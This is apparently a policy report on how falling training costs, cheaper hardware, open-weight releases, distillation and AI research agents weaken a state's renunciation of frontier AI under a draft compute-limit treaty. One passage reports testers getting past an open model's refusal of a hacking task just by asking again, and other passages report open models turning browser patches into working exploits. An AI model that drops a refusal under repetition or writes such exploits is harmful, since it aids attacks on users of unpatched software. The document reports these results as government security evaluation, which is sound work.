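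Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, tries to divide the whole improvement into changes to the core learning method, better data, techniques for handling long texts, and engineering that makes fuller use of a particular set of chips. Gains from this engineering are limited because a chip cannot be more than 100% busy. He also sets aside changes such as step-by-step reasoning, which he thinks efficiency figures describe badly. He estimates that changes to the core learning method, excluding the transformer and the 2022 correction, have probably contributed less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year.

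As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a recent small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a 600-fold fall. He suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, better learning methods 5×, chip-specific engineering 2.5× and better data 8×, though he says he is no expert and offers the split only as a plausible one. Under that split, methods and data together account for 40× over seven years, or 1.7× a year, which is close to the rate that Patel and Han measured.

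Other evidence points to faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by 700× between 2019 and 2026, while Byrnes attributes only 100× to everything except hardware. A reply to Byrnes, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points out that DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched two later families of open models on a common-sense test with about a tenth of their compute. DeepMind's paper didn't clearly explain why, so evidently reading about a model is not always enough to reproduce its efficiency.

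### What companies keep to themselves

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson tried to measure how much of the improvement belongs to individual companies in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*. They collected scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They then fitted the equation

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

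where y is a model's score, c is its training compute, δ depends on the release period and ν on the developer. Whatever the equation cannot otherwise explain goes into ε, the effect of the individual model.

Dividing each effect by β, estimated at 0.789, converts it into an equivalent increase in compute, measured in powers of ten. For the latest period δ was 0.692, so the progress shared by all developers since the first period was worth as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5×. The midpoints of the two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so shared progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3× to 4× a year.

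Estimated shared progress had already reached 7.8× by the intermediate period. The data show no further improvement after that, though they are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. Among the ten major developers alone, shared progress was only about 2×, and the margin of error includes no progress. Much of the 7.5× may therefore reflect smaller developers catching up.

Differences between developers were larger. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as a typical small developer, while DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. After adjusting for release date, Mertens and colleagues also found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between models near the top and bottom of the range within the same company, so a company that owns a good method evidently cannot apply it equally well every time.

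The results are least informative about the companies whose secrets matter most. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic suggest an advantage of around 10×, but the margins of error are so wide that there may be no advantage at all. The compute figures for many closed models are also outsiders' estimates, and the study leaves out reasoning models.

Greater compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, but methods mattered much more below it. To score 15% after correcting for guessing, the major developers needed 10²³·¹ FLOP at the start of the period and 10²¹·⁴ at the end, a fall of about 50×. Shared progress and company-specific methods contributed about equally to this fall. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000×, but that figure depends on whichever single model did best. Even 50× overstates the fall, because the last model in the comparison, Nvidia's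 Minitron 4B, was made by shrinking and retraining a larger model, and the compute used for the larger model isn't counted.

When a state signs a renunciation of frontier AI, the capability it gives up is at or near the frontier, where a shortage of compute is hard to make up for. Some years later, the same capability is well below the frontier, and good methods can replace much of the compute needed to reach it.

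### Which gains reach a state that has stopped

A state that trains no frontier models can still read papers and download public datasets. Patel and Han measured almost exactly the efficiency gain these provide, and found it to be 1.57× a year. Their figure is probably too low for a capable state, because it comes from very small models and omits post-training and synthetic data. The 3× to 4× a year that Mertens and colleagues found is probably closer to the upper end of what such a state could gain, since progress shared by active developers includes practical knowledge that never appears in papers.

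A reasonable range for the public part of the gain is therefore about 1.6× to 4× a year, compared with Epoch AI's best guess of 10× for the whole field. If a capability needs ten times the compute that a treaty allows, public progress alone would close the gap in about five years at the lower rate and 20 months at the higher. The range is only a rough guide because the rates come from different tests and model sizes.

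Efficiency gains that companies keep private also spread, but more slowly and less predictably. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that every frontier company regularly finds improvements, often of about 1.2×, sometimes 2× and occasionally 10×. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, such knowledge can reach other laboratories when researchers talk to each other, change jobs or work out a method from public information. A state that forbids frontier research would probably benefit less from these routes, because researchers from leading laboratories would have little reason to move there and its own researchers would get less practice in working out unpublished methods.

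If such a state broke out, it would have to rediscover some private methods by experiment. The usual estimates omit the compute for those experiments because they count only the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute went into final runs in 2024. Epoch AI found that final runs were also a minority of research and development compute spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Followers should need fewer experiments than leaders, but a state that knows only the published methods will need more experiments than a state whose engineers have recently worked at the frontier.

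Secrecy about methods protects this gap only while companies keep their models' weights private too.

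## Cheaper hardware and the total cost in money

Training gets cheaper when a dollar buys more computing, even if training methods do not improve. Hardware price-performance measures this by dividing the number of operations a chip performs each second by its price. The result depends on the type of operation and the price used.

Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures performance on 32-bit numbers, which are accurate to about seven decimal digits, so that old and new chips can be compared fairly. Neural networks work well with much less precise numbers. A 16-bit number takes up half the memory of a 32-bit one and needs a smaller circuit to multiply, so a chip of the same size can perform more operations per second. Pilz and colleagues report that hardware support for less precise formats has raised price-performance up to tenfold. These gains will run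 out because developers can halve the number of bits only a few more times.

The price can cover the chip alone or include a share of the server and networking equipment, or it can be an hourly rent. Rents also cover electricity, buildings and the owner's profit.

### The trend up to 2025

Epoch AI's latest estimate covers AI chips sold from 2023 through 2025. For each quarter, it divides the combined peak speed of the chips sold by the money spent on them. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. In Epoch AI's earlier work, performance per dollar doubled every 2.1 to 2.5 years, or grew by about 30% to 40% a year.

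Growth ran at 6% a year until mid-2024 and then at roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over sales. A trend fitted to a single changeover is a weak guide to the next few years. The chip speeds also come from specification sheets, and chips run slower in real training. On the other hand, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits it works with, so the 49% leaves out what a developer saves by switching to lower-precision numbers.

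An average over all buyers is a poor guide to the costs of a state that cannot buy the best chips. Nvidia designed the H20 for China, to comply with US export rules. In the third quarter of 2025, a dollar spent on H20s bought about a third as much performance as a dollar spent on H100s, and a seventh as much as a dollar spent on GB300s, Nvidia's newest chip.

### Rising rents in 2026

A shortage pushed prices up in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Demand had jumped, partly because of AI coding tools, and expensive memory had raised the price of new servers. Even a cluster of 64 chips was hard to find, and half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked had sold out.

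Prices kept rising into the autumn. The hourly rent for an H100 on Ornn, a platform for trading AI computing, reached $3.28 on 7 September, 22% more than a month earlier (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*). Later that month the cloud company Nebius announced its second round of price increases in three months, raising prices for selected Nvidia chips by 17% to 21% (KSL, *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*). The market then seems to have turned. Around the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden excess of supply.

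A training run at the draft treaty's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 556,000 H100-hours if the chips run at half their peak speed. That would have cost $0.9 million at the contract rate of October 2025 and $1.8 million at Ornn's rate of September 2026. The two rates are for different kinds of rental, so the true increase was probably smaller. Still, anyone renting H100s in 2026 paid more for the same computing than a year before. It is unclear whether buyers of new chips did too, because Epoch AI's series stops before the shortage.

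### Multiplying the two gains

If hardware price-performance improves by a factor h each year and better methods cut the required compute by a factor a, a training run that costs C today will cost

C / (h × a)^t

after t years. The table applies this to a run that costs $100 million today. It uses 3× and 10× for methods, and for hardware both the current 1.49× and a more cautious 1.37×, which is close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval.

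| Yearly gain from methods | Yearly gain from hardware | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.37× | $24 million | $5.9 million | $1.4 million | $350,000 |
| 3× | 1.49× | $22 million | $5.0 million | $1.1 million | $250,000 |
| 10× | 1.37× | $7.3 million | $530,000 | $39,000 | $2,800 |
| 10× | 1.49× | $6.7 million | $450,000 | $30,000 | $2,000 |

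The four-year figure depends little on the hardware rate, but it changes more than a hundredfold between the 3× and 10× rates for methods. Because better methods account for most of the fall in cost, a chip shortage would have a limited effect. If the price of computing doubled and stayed there, the cost of the run would fall to each level in the first row only about six months later.

The figures of $2,000 and $2,800 are hard to believe because the 10× rate rests largely on models released within a year or two of each other. Over the longer period between GPT-3 in 2020 and gpt-oss-20b in 2025, Epoch AI found only 2× to 5× a year.

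The formula also covers only the computing for one successful run. As Pilz and colleagues point out, large runs need talented engineers, and their model assumes that the developer has enough data. Salaries do not fall with the price of chips. Suppose fifty engineers cost $300,000 each for a year, or $15 million together. On the first row of the table, computing becomes 285 times cheaper in four years, but the total cost falls only by a factor of 7.5, from $115 million to a little over $15 million.

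Failed and preparatory experiments add to the total cost, although their cost also falls as hardware improves. A low price does not help a buyer who cannot get chips, either because export controls block the sale or because, as in early 2026, the chips are all taken.

### The cost of reproducing GPT-2

The best-documented fall in cost is for GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained in 2019. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, tried to match it as cheaply as possible with nanochat, a small open-source program, and explained the cost calculations in *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100* (2026).

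OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours at $8 per chip-hour, while Karpathy trained his model on eight H100s for 3.04 hours at $3 per chip-hour. His model scored slightly higher than GPT-2 on CORE, a measure that combines 22 tests. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Karpathy calculated that the cost had fallen by a factor of about 2.5 a year. At that rate, a $100 million run would cost $2.6 million after four years, which is more than seven times the figure in the first row of the table.

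The number of chip-hours fell 221-fold and the price of a chip-hour fell 2.7-fold. These figures don't separate hardware from methods, because an H100 does much more in an hour than a TPU v3. Seven years of hardware progress at 1.37× to 1.49× a year would make computing 9 to 16 times cheaper, leaving a factor of roughly 37 to 66 for better methods, data and engineering. Byrnes attributes only 6× to hardware, which leaves 100×. Hardware therefore contributed perhaps 1.3× to 1.5× a year, and everything else 1.7× to 1.9×. The split can't be much more precise, because cloud rents in 2019 and 2026 included unknown profit margins.

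The next reduction is easier to interpret because the hardware stayed the same. By 4 March 2026, Karpathy and another contributor had cut the time on eight H100s from 3.04 to 2.02 hours, lowering the cost to about $48. Most of the saving came from switching to a different training dataset. An earlier version that used 8-bit numbers and changed the model size had saved only 4%, so faster arithmetic on a specification sheet does not always make a run much faster.

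The $43,000 and $73 figures both exclude labor and the experiments that led up to the final run. GPT-2 is also far too weak to be a concern for a treaty, and its cheap reproduction is weak evidence about whether the cost of reproducing a frontier model would fall in the same way.

### Why running a model takes so few chips

Training and running a model use similar arithmetic in very different amounts. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. Training takes about six per parameter for each token of text, because the computer must also work backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each parameter. Training repeats this process for trillions of tokens.

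Pre-training Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, would take about 2,000 H100s three months at half their peak speed. Running it mainly requires enough memory to hold its 72 billion parameters, which take up 144 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so two are enough to run the model, though they would need almost 250 years to train it.

Serving many users can require as much computation as pre-training. Qwen2.5-72B reaches that point after producing 54 trillion tokens. A state can run one copy of a model on a few chips, but it still needs large data centres to run millions of copies at once.

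### How fast running costs fall

The most careful measurement of running costs comes from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. They took the number of tokens each model used to complete a benchmark and multiplied it by the lowest token prices on offer at various dates between April 2024 and November 2025. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t

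where t is time and logit(score) is ln(score/(1 − score)). The coefficient β₂ gives the change in price over time for models with the same score.

Among models with the best score for their price, the price of a given score fell 5× to 10× a year on difficult science questions and competition mathematics. The rate for software engineering looked similar but was based on only 19 models. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were poor value for money, the falls were smaller by almost half.

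These figures are more useful than prices per token because they count the whole cost of running a benchmark. Earlier work based on token prices found falls of 10× to 1,000× a year, but newer reasoning models use many more tokens to answer the same question, which cancels part of the saving.

Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower profits. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any company with chips can offer, so competition should keep prices close to costs. They divided the fall in those models' prices by the fall in hardware prices and attributed the remaining fall, about 3× a year, to better methods.

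A state that runs models on its own chips gains from better methods and hardware but not from lower profits elsewhere. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure closer to the relevant one for such a state. It combines a yearly gain of 3× from methods with 1.5× from hardware and concludes that the cost of a fixed workload falls at least 4× a year. At 4× a year, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years.

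Prices fell 31× a year in the highest band of scores on the science questions, compared with 1.7× in the lowest. If that pattern holds, the price of running a capability that is close to the frontier when a state renounces it will fall fastest in the first years of the agreement. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest frontier models rose by 3× to 18× a year, because they were larger and reasoned at greater length.

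A drop in the cost of running AI models does not reliably indicate that training costs are falling at the same rate. A developer can train a smaller model on more text, which makes the training run more expensive and the finished model cheaper to use.

### Limits in chips and limits in operations

The unit in which an agreement states its limit determines how hardware progress affects it. Rahman reports in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that the speed of AI chips in 16-bit arithmetic has grown by 36% a year. At that rate, if an agreement allowed anyone to keep sixteen chips of any type, the permitted computing speed would more than triple in four years. Sixteen of the later chips would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 months, whereas sixteen H100s need four years.

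The draft treaty avoids this by counting H100-equivalents, so faster chips use up the allowance sooner. But its definition must specify a number format, or a chip built for very low-precision arithmetic could count as one H100 or as several. The price of the allowed hardware will still fall. At the current rate reported by Epoch AI, it would drop from about $500,000 in 2025 to about $100,000 in 2029, and many more people could afford an unmonitored cluster.

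A limit on training operations stays the same when hardware improves, but it does not restrict running existing models. A limit on chips does restrict this, but the draft's limit is too loose to matter much for running a single copy, because sixteen H100s together have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the largest open-weight models.

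## Open-weight models and the falling need for skill

Better methods and cheaper chips make a training run less expensive. A released model lets a state skip most of the run.

DeepSeek's models illustrate how much training compute a download can replace. The company released the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then built its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, from them. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of V3 at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the total for the May 2025 version of R1 at about 4.0 × 10²⁴. More than four-fifths of the compute behind R1 had therefore gone into weights that anyone could download. The remaining roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP raised the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from 133 to 142.

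The draft treaty allows at most sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities. Running at half speed, they would need about sixteen years to do all of that training but less than three to do the last part. The last part is also below the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, while the total is four times the ceiling. An agreement therefore has to specify whether the compute somebody else used to train downloaded weights counts toward the limit.

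Later open-weight models are more capable. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and scored 148, close to the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025. But a state can adapt and extend such a model without being able to reproduce it or knowing how to make the next one. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for the training data.

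### Why a release is permanent

A company that keeps its model's weights private can watch for misuse, repair its safeguards, ban users and withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because people can copy the weights and run them on private systems. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still works after release, but anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by asking again, without having to undo the training.

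AISI is concerned about misuse by criminals and other attackers, but the permanence of open-weight releases matters just as much for a renunciation. Each release raises the minimum level from which a state would start a breakout. If the developer's government later joins the agreement, it can stop further releases but cannot lower that minimum. A foreign supplier also cannot cut off the state's access, as it could if the state rented the model over the internet.

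### How distillation works

Developers can also use a released model to train another through distillation. They run the released model, called the teacher, on a large set of prompts and train a second model, called the student, to produce the same outputs. The student is usually smaller.

The outputs can include the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word. After "The surgeon washed her", a teacher might give "hands" 80%, "face" 5% and "car" 1%. Ordinary training text shows only the word that the writer happened to use. At each position, the student's training reduces

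−Σ tᵢ log sᵢ

where tᵢ is the teacher's probability for word i and sᵢ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. In ordinary training, t is 1 for the word that came next and 0 for all others, so each example carries less information.

The classic example of distillation is DistilBERT, a smaller 2019 copy of Google's language model BERT. Epoch AI reports that it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. Both models were tiny by today's standards, so the same ratio may not hold for a frontier model.

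Companies that sell access to closed models usually show customers only the finished text. A student model can still learn from that text, especially from worked solutions and code, but the company can detect heavy use and block the account. With an open-weight teacher, the state has the teacher's full output probabilities and runs everything in its own data centre.

Distillation may copy common abilities better than rare ones. The British and American government institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a later Moonshot model, on ExploitBench, which measures the ability to turn software flaws into working attacks. Kimi K3 beat earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading US models by a wide margin and failed at the hardest levels. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible, but training with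 less compute could have the same effect.

### How far open models lag

The simplest way to measure how far open-weight models lag is to take one model's score and find when a closed model first matched it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

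Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. A lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so release-day lags are shorter than averages over time. Other release-day lags in Raschka's data include 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model lagged the leading closed model by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, up from three months in an earlier analysis of 2023 to October 2025. For each day, it found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. Because scores are uncertain, it resampled the benchmark results many times and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grows to six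 months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than the closed model's.

Governments have measured the lag between open and closed models most closely in cybersecurity, where it matters to them in its own right. AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks on computer networks. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had found lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

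CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) likewise matched the model's cyber skills to those of a closed model from February, and its overall ability to that of one from December 2025, six months before. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag of the newer GLM-5.3 at six to seven months, a little longer than most of AISI's range. AISI had given a reason to expect this when it warned that its result could not predict how soon open models would repeat the unusually large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026.

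Mozilla used a different scale, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests how capable AI models are. METR records how long skilled people need for a task and then finds a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Mozilla calculated that the best closed models had a horizon 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and that the closed models' horizon doubled every 5.5 months. The lag follows from the two figures:

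5.5 × log₂(1.74) ≈ 4.4 months

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General index, December 2026 | 3 months (Kimi K3.1 Pro), 6 months (Ergo) |
| Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| CAISI | Overall ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
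| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

### What the choice of tests does to the lag

Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, shows most clearly that the measured lag of open-weight models depends on the test. On Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin then repeated the calculation for 18 of the company's measures and found that their average lag stayed just under five months throughout the period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately.

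The date projected by the line has now arrived, and on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind. The line and Raschka's figure are based on different indexes, but the flat average was evidently the better predictor.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, 2026) argues against following any fixed set of tests over several years, because models soon become too capable for each set to measure. It instead divides the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own). In each era, a closed laboratory takes the lead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. In each new era, open models matched the first closed model in half the time it had taken in the previous era.

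That trend is faster than any average suggests, but it concerns the first model of the era. By the time an open model matches it, the closed laboratories have newer models. For a treaty, this cycle of closed models jumping ahead and open models catching up matters more than the trend. A state that renounces a capability just after a jump may find the open substitutes far behind at first, even if the average lag is short.

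Two other problems make the measured lags too short. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, probably because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so the true frontier is ahead of the one outsiders can measure. AISI points to a smaller error that makes the lags too long, since its testers made no special effort to get the most out of the open models.

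A lag of three to seven months is a fair working range for abilities that common benchmarks measure. Evidence from Kimi K3 suggests the lag is longer on the hardest tasks, which are also the ones a renunciation is most likely to cover.

### AI models as research engineers

Weights and chips are of little use to a state that has nobody who can work with them. Few people can advance the frontier, which has been a constraint, but AI models now do a growing part of their work.

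*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's results from November. The best public models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

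Research involves deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests these decisions separately by splitting the work between two AI agents. The model under test, the "Researcher", describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every trial, writes the code, runs it on one H100 and reports the result. The Researcher then plans the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until it has used 40 hours of computing or 120 hours have passed.

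Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks of this kind, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model, and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. They recruited 24 human experts, some recently at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to work under the same conditions as the models, without AI help in planning. They compared each model with the best human attempt at each task, and counted a model that reached the same score with half the computing time as twice as efficient.

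Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. At that rate, it would match a human's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

This saves time on the same hardware, because each experiment has to finish before the next begins, but it does not mean that a developer could use fewer chips. For a state in a hurry, saving time matters more than saving chips. The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months, so the main advantage of recent models is that they reach a good answer sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, which suit AI models better than much real research does.

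### How much of this open models can do

The leading results come from closed models. A company could refuse to sell these to a state that had broken an agreement, so the state can count only on open models.

The lag gives a rough idea of what open models can do. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model 4.4 months behind has a horizon 2.3 times shorter, or about 12 hours instead of 27. If open models also trail by four to seven months at choosing experiments, and efficiency at that task doubles every three months, they would be roughly half to nine-tenths as efficient as TasteVal's best experts. These conversions assume that research ability spreads as fast as general ability, which is doubtful because the lag varies across tests. They also show that when the leaders speed up, the gap in ability widens even if the lag in months stays the same.

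Security work provides direct evidence that a downloadable model can now do some of the work of finding and exploiting software flaws, which used to require specialists. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Open models are also cheap to run. At the developers' list prices, each run of AISI's long network attacks cost about $85 with the closed models used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far. A state with few experts could therefore run many copies in parallel and have its experts check the results.

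### Where know-how still matters

METR's tasks are unlike work in a laboratory. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* cautions that they are self-contained, while most real work depends on earlier conversations, familiarity with existing code and knowledge that people have never written down. A two-hour task is one that a new employee could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project might need far less time.

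Models are also weaker at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Anthropic built a benchmark from 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model must pick the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing.

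*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of that work but fell far short on concrete approaches. The test is strict because a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a miss, but concrete approaches are where a developer would most need help with an unpublished method.

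The companies act as though their know-how is worth protecting. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". A company has commercial motives for saying this, but it would gain little by hiding what its rivals could easily work out with models already on sale.

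Even using a finished model takes some skill. Mozilla reports a survey of developers in which open models reached everyday use in products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. About a quarter of respondents said open models were complex to deploy and host, and a fifth cited a lack of specialist support. A government can hire people to handle these problems more easily than a small company can.

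How much these gaps would delay a breakout depends on its aim. A state that only wants to match a known capability does not have to choose a promising research direction. It needs people or models that can write the code, plan experiments and fix what fails, and current models are good at much of this. It also needs to keep thousands of chips working together for months. TasteVal provides little evidence on this, since every experiment ran on a single H100. Open models help a state with a few hundred experienced engineers a great deal, but they probably do not yet replace such a team in a state that has none.

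### If the frontier stops and releases continue

If the leading laboratories stopped at the level of their best public models while developers of open-weight models carried on, an open model would reach that level in about three to seven months, assuming the recent lags hold. A state that had renounced frontier AI could then download the capability it had given up, without having trained anything.

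No such freeze has happened, and the lags were measured while the leaders were still improving their models. Catching up could be faster if the closed models stayed on sale, because the followers could keep distilling from models that no longer changed. The followers would take longer to match any stronger models that the laboratories had not released, which they could not study or distil.

The scenario also requires open-weight developers whom the agreement does not bind. Kimi K2.5 took almost six times the compute that the draft treaty allows, so if China joined and complied, its companies could not lawfully train another model with that much compute. They would have to wait until better methods could reach the same capability with less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The lag, now a matter of months, would then depend on the pace of efficiency gains, at least until somebody outside the agreement released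 a model.

A state that renounces frontier AI on its own has no such delay. The released models also soon become easier to run. In 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

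## Whether matching an old frontier restores what was given up

Suppose a state renounces frontier AI in 2026. If by 2030 it could train a model as good as the best of 2026 for a small fraction of the original price, it would have regained the ability it gave up. But that ability may no longer be worth much, because other countries will have the models of 2030. If the value of frontier AI lies in being ahead, cheaper access to old capabilities hardly weakens the renunciation.

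This objection assumes that somebody has kept the frontier moving. Even then, it holds for some uses of AI and fails for others.

### A frozen frontier and a moving one

If every state halts at the 2026 level, no better models will exist in 2030. A state that breaks out then and matches the best model of 2026 equals the world's leaders, and any further progress puts it ahead. It may even recover more than it gave up. Suppose the best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train when the halt began, and methods have since become a hundred times more efficient. Matching that model now takes 10²⁴ FLOP, so a state that can still muster 10²⁶ FLOP can surpass it. The gain beyond the old frontier would be less than a hundredfold, because some of the savings only help to reproduce known results.

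Pilz and colleagues see the same weakness in proposals for AI developers to pause together when a model looks too dangerous. Such a pause works while few developers can reach the dangerous level, but falling costs let more developers reach it. A long pause might then need global coordination and strict oversight of computing, and they doubt that even this would fully control the spread of dangerous capabilities.

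Cheaper training helps both the states that renounce frontier AI and those that keep developing it, but the leading developers have also raised their spending. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, more than twenty times as much as GPT-3 three years earlier. Pilz and colleagues conclude that the largest investors can keep or extend their lead while older capabilities spread.

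The renouncing state may have been the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a race between a leader and a follower, and distinguishes calendar lag, the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, from catch-up time, how long the leader could halt before the follower caught up. If the follower can repeat six months of the leader's progress in three, a six-month lag allows a halt of only three months. After that, others advance the frontier beyond the former leader's level, and falling costs make it cheaper for the former leader to reach levels that others have already passed.

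### Dangers that do not depend on a rival's level

AI help with biological weapons has an absolute value, because a pathogen is just as deadly when a foreign laboratory owns a better model. Pilz and colleagues suggest that specialised models of how viral proteins interact with their hosts could aid a weapons programme without much computing. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. Sixteen H100s at half speed could do that much computation in under four hours, and the draft treaty would not require approval for the run. A general-purpose model able to guide a whole weapons project would probably need far more. But the danger grows as the cost of training such a model falls, however far ahead the leading laboratories are.

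Falling costs do little to restore an advantage over rivals who keep improving. In algorithmic trading, a slightly faster program takes the profit before others can act, so a bank that can cheaply build the best program of four years ago still loses to a bank with this year's. Pilz and colleagues call this zero-sum competition, in which all the value comes from beating an opponent. Much military advantage works similarly. Software that won every simulated air battle in 2026 would be a poor defence against an air force with the software of 2030, although it could still defeat an air force with nothing comparable.

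The value of an old cyberattack capability depends on the target. A model behind the frontier is good enough to attack software whose users have not yet received a patch, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed. If defenders have already used stronger models to find and fix flaws, an attacker using that model has fewer left to exploit.

Defences can therefore change how dangerous a fixed capability level is. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out that a model of a given ability may pose less risk once society has learned to manage it. The risk can also grow, for example if more people become willing to misuse such models.

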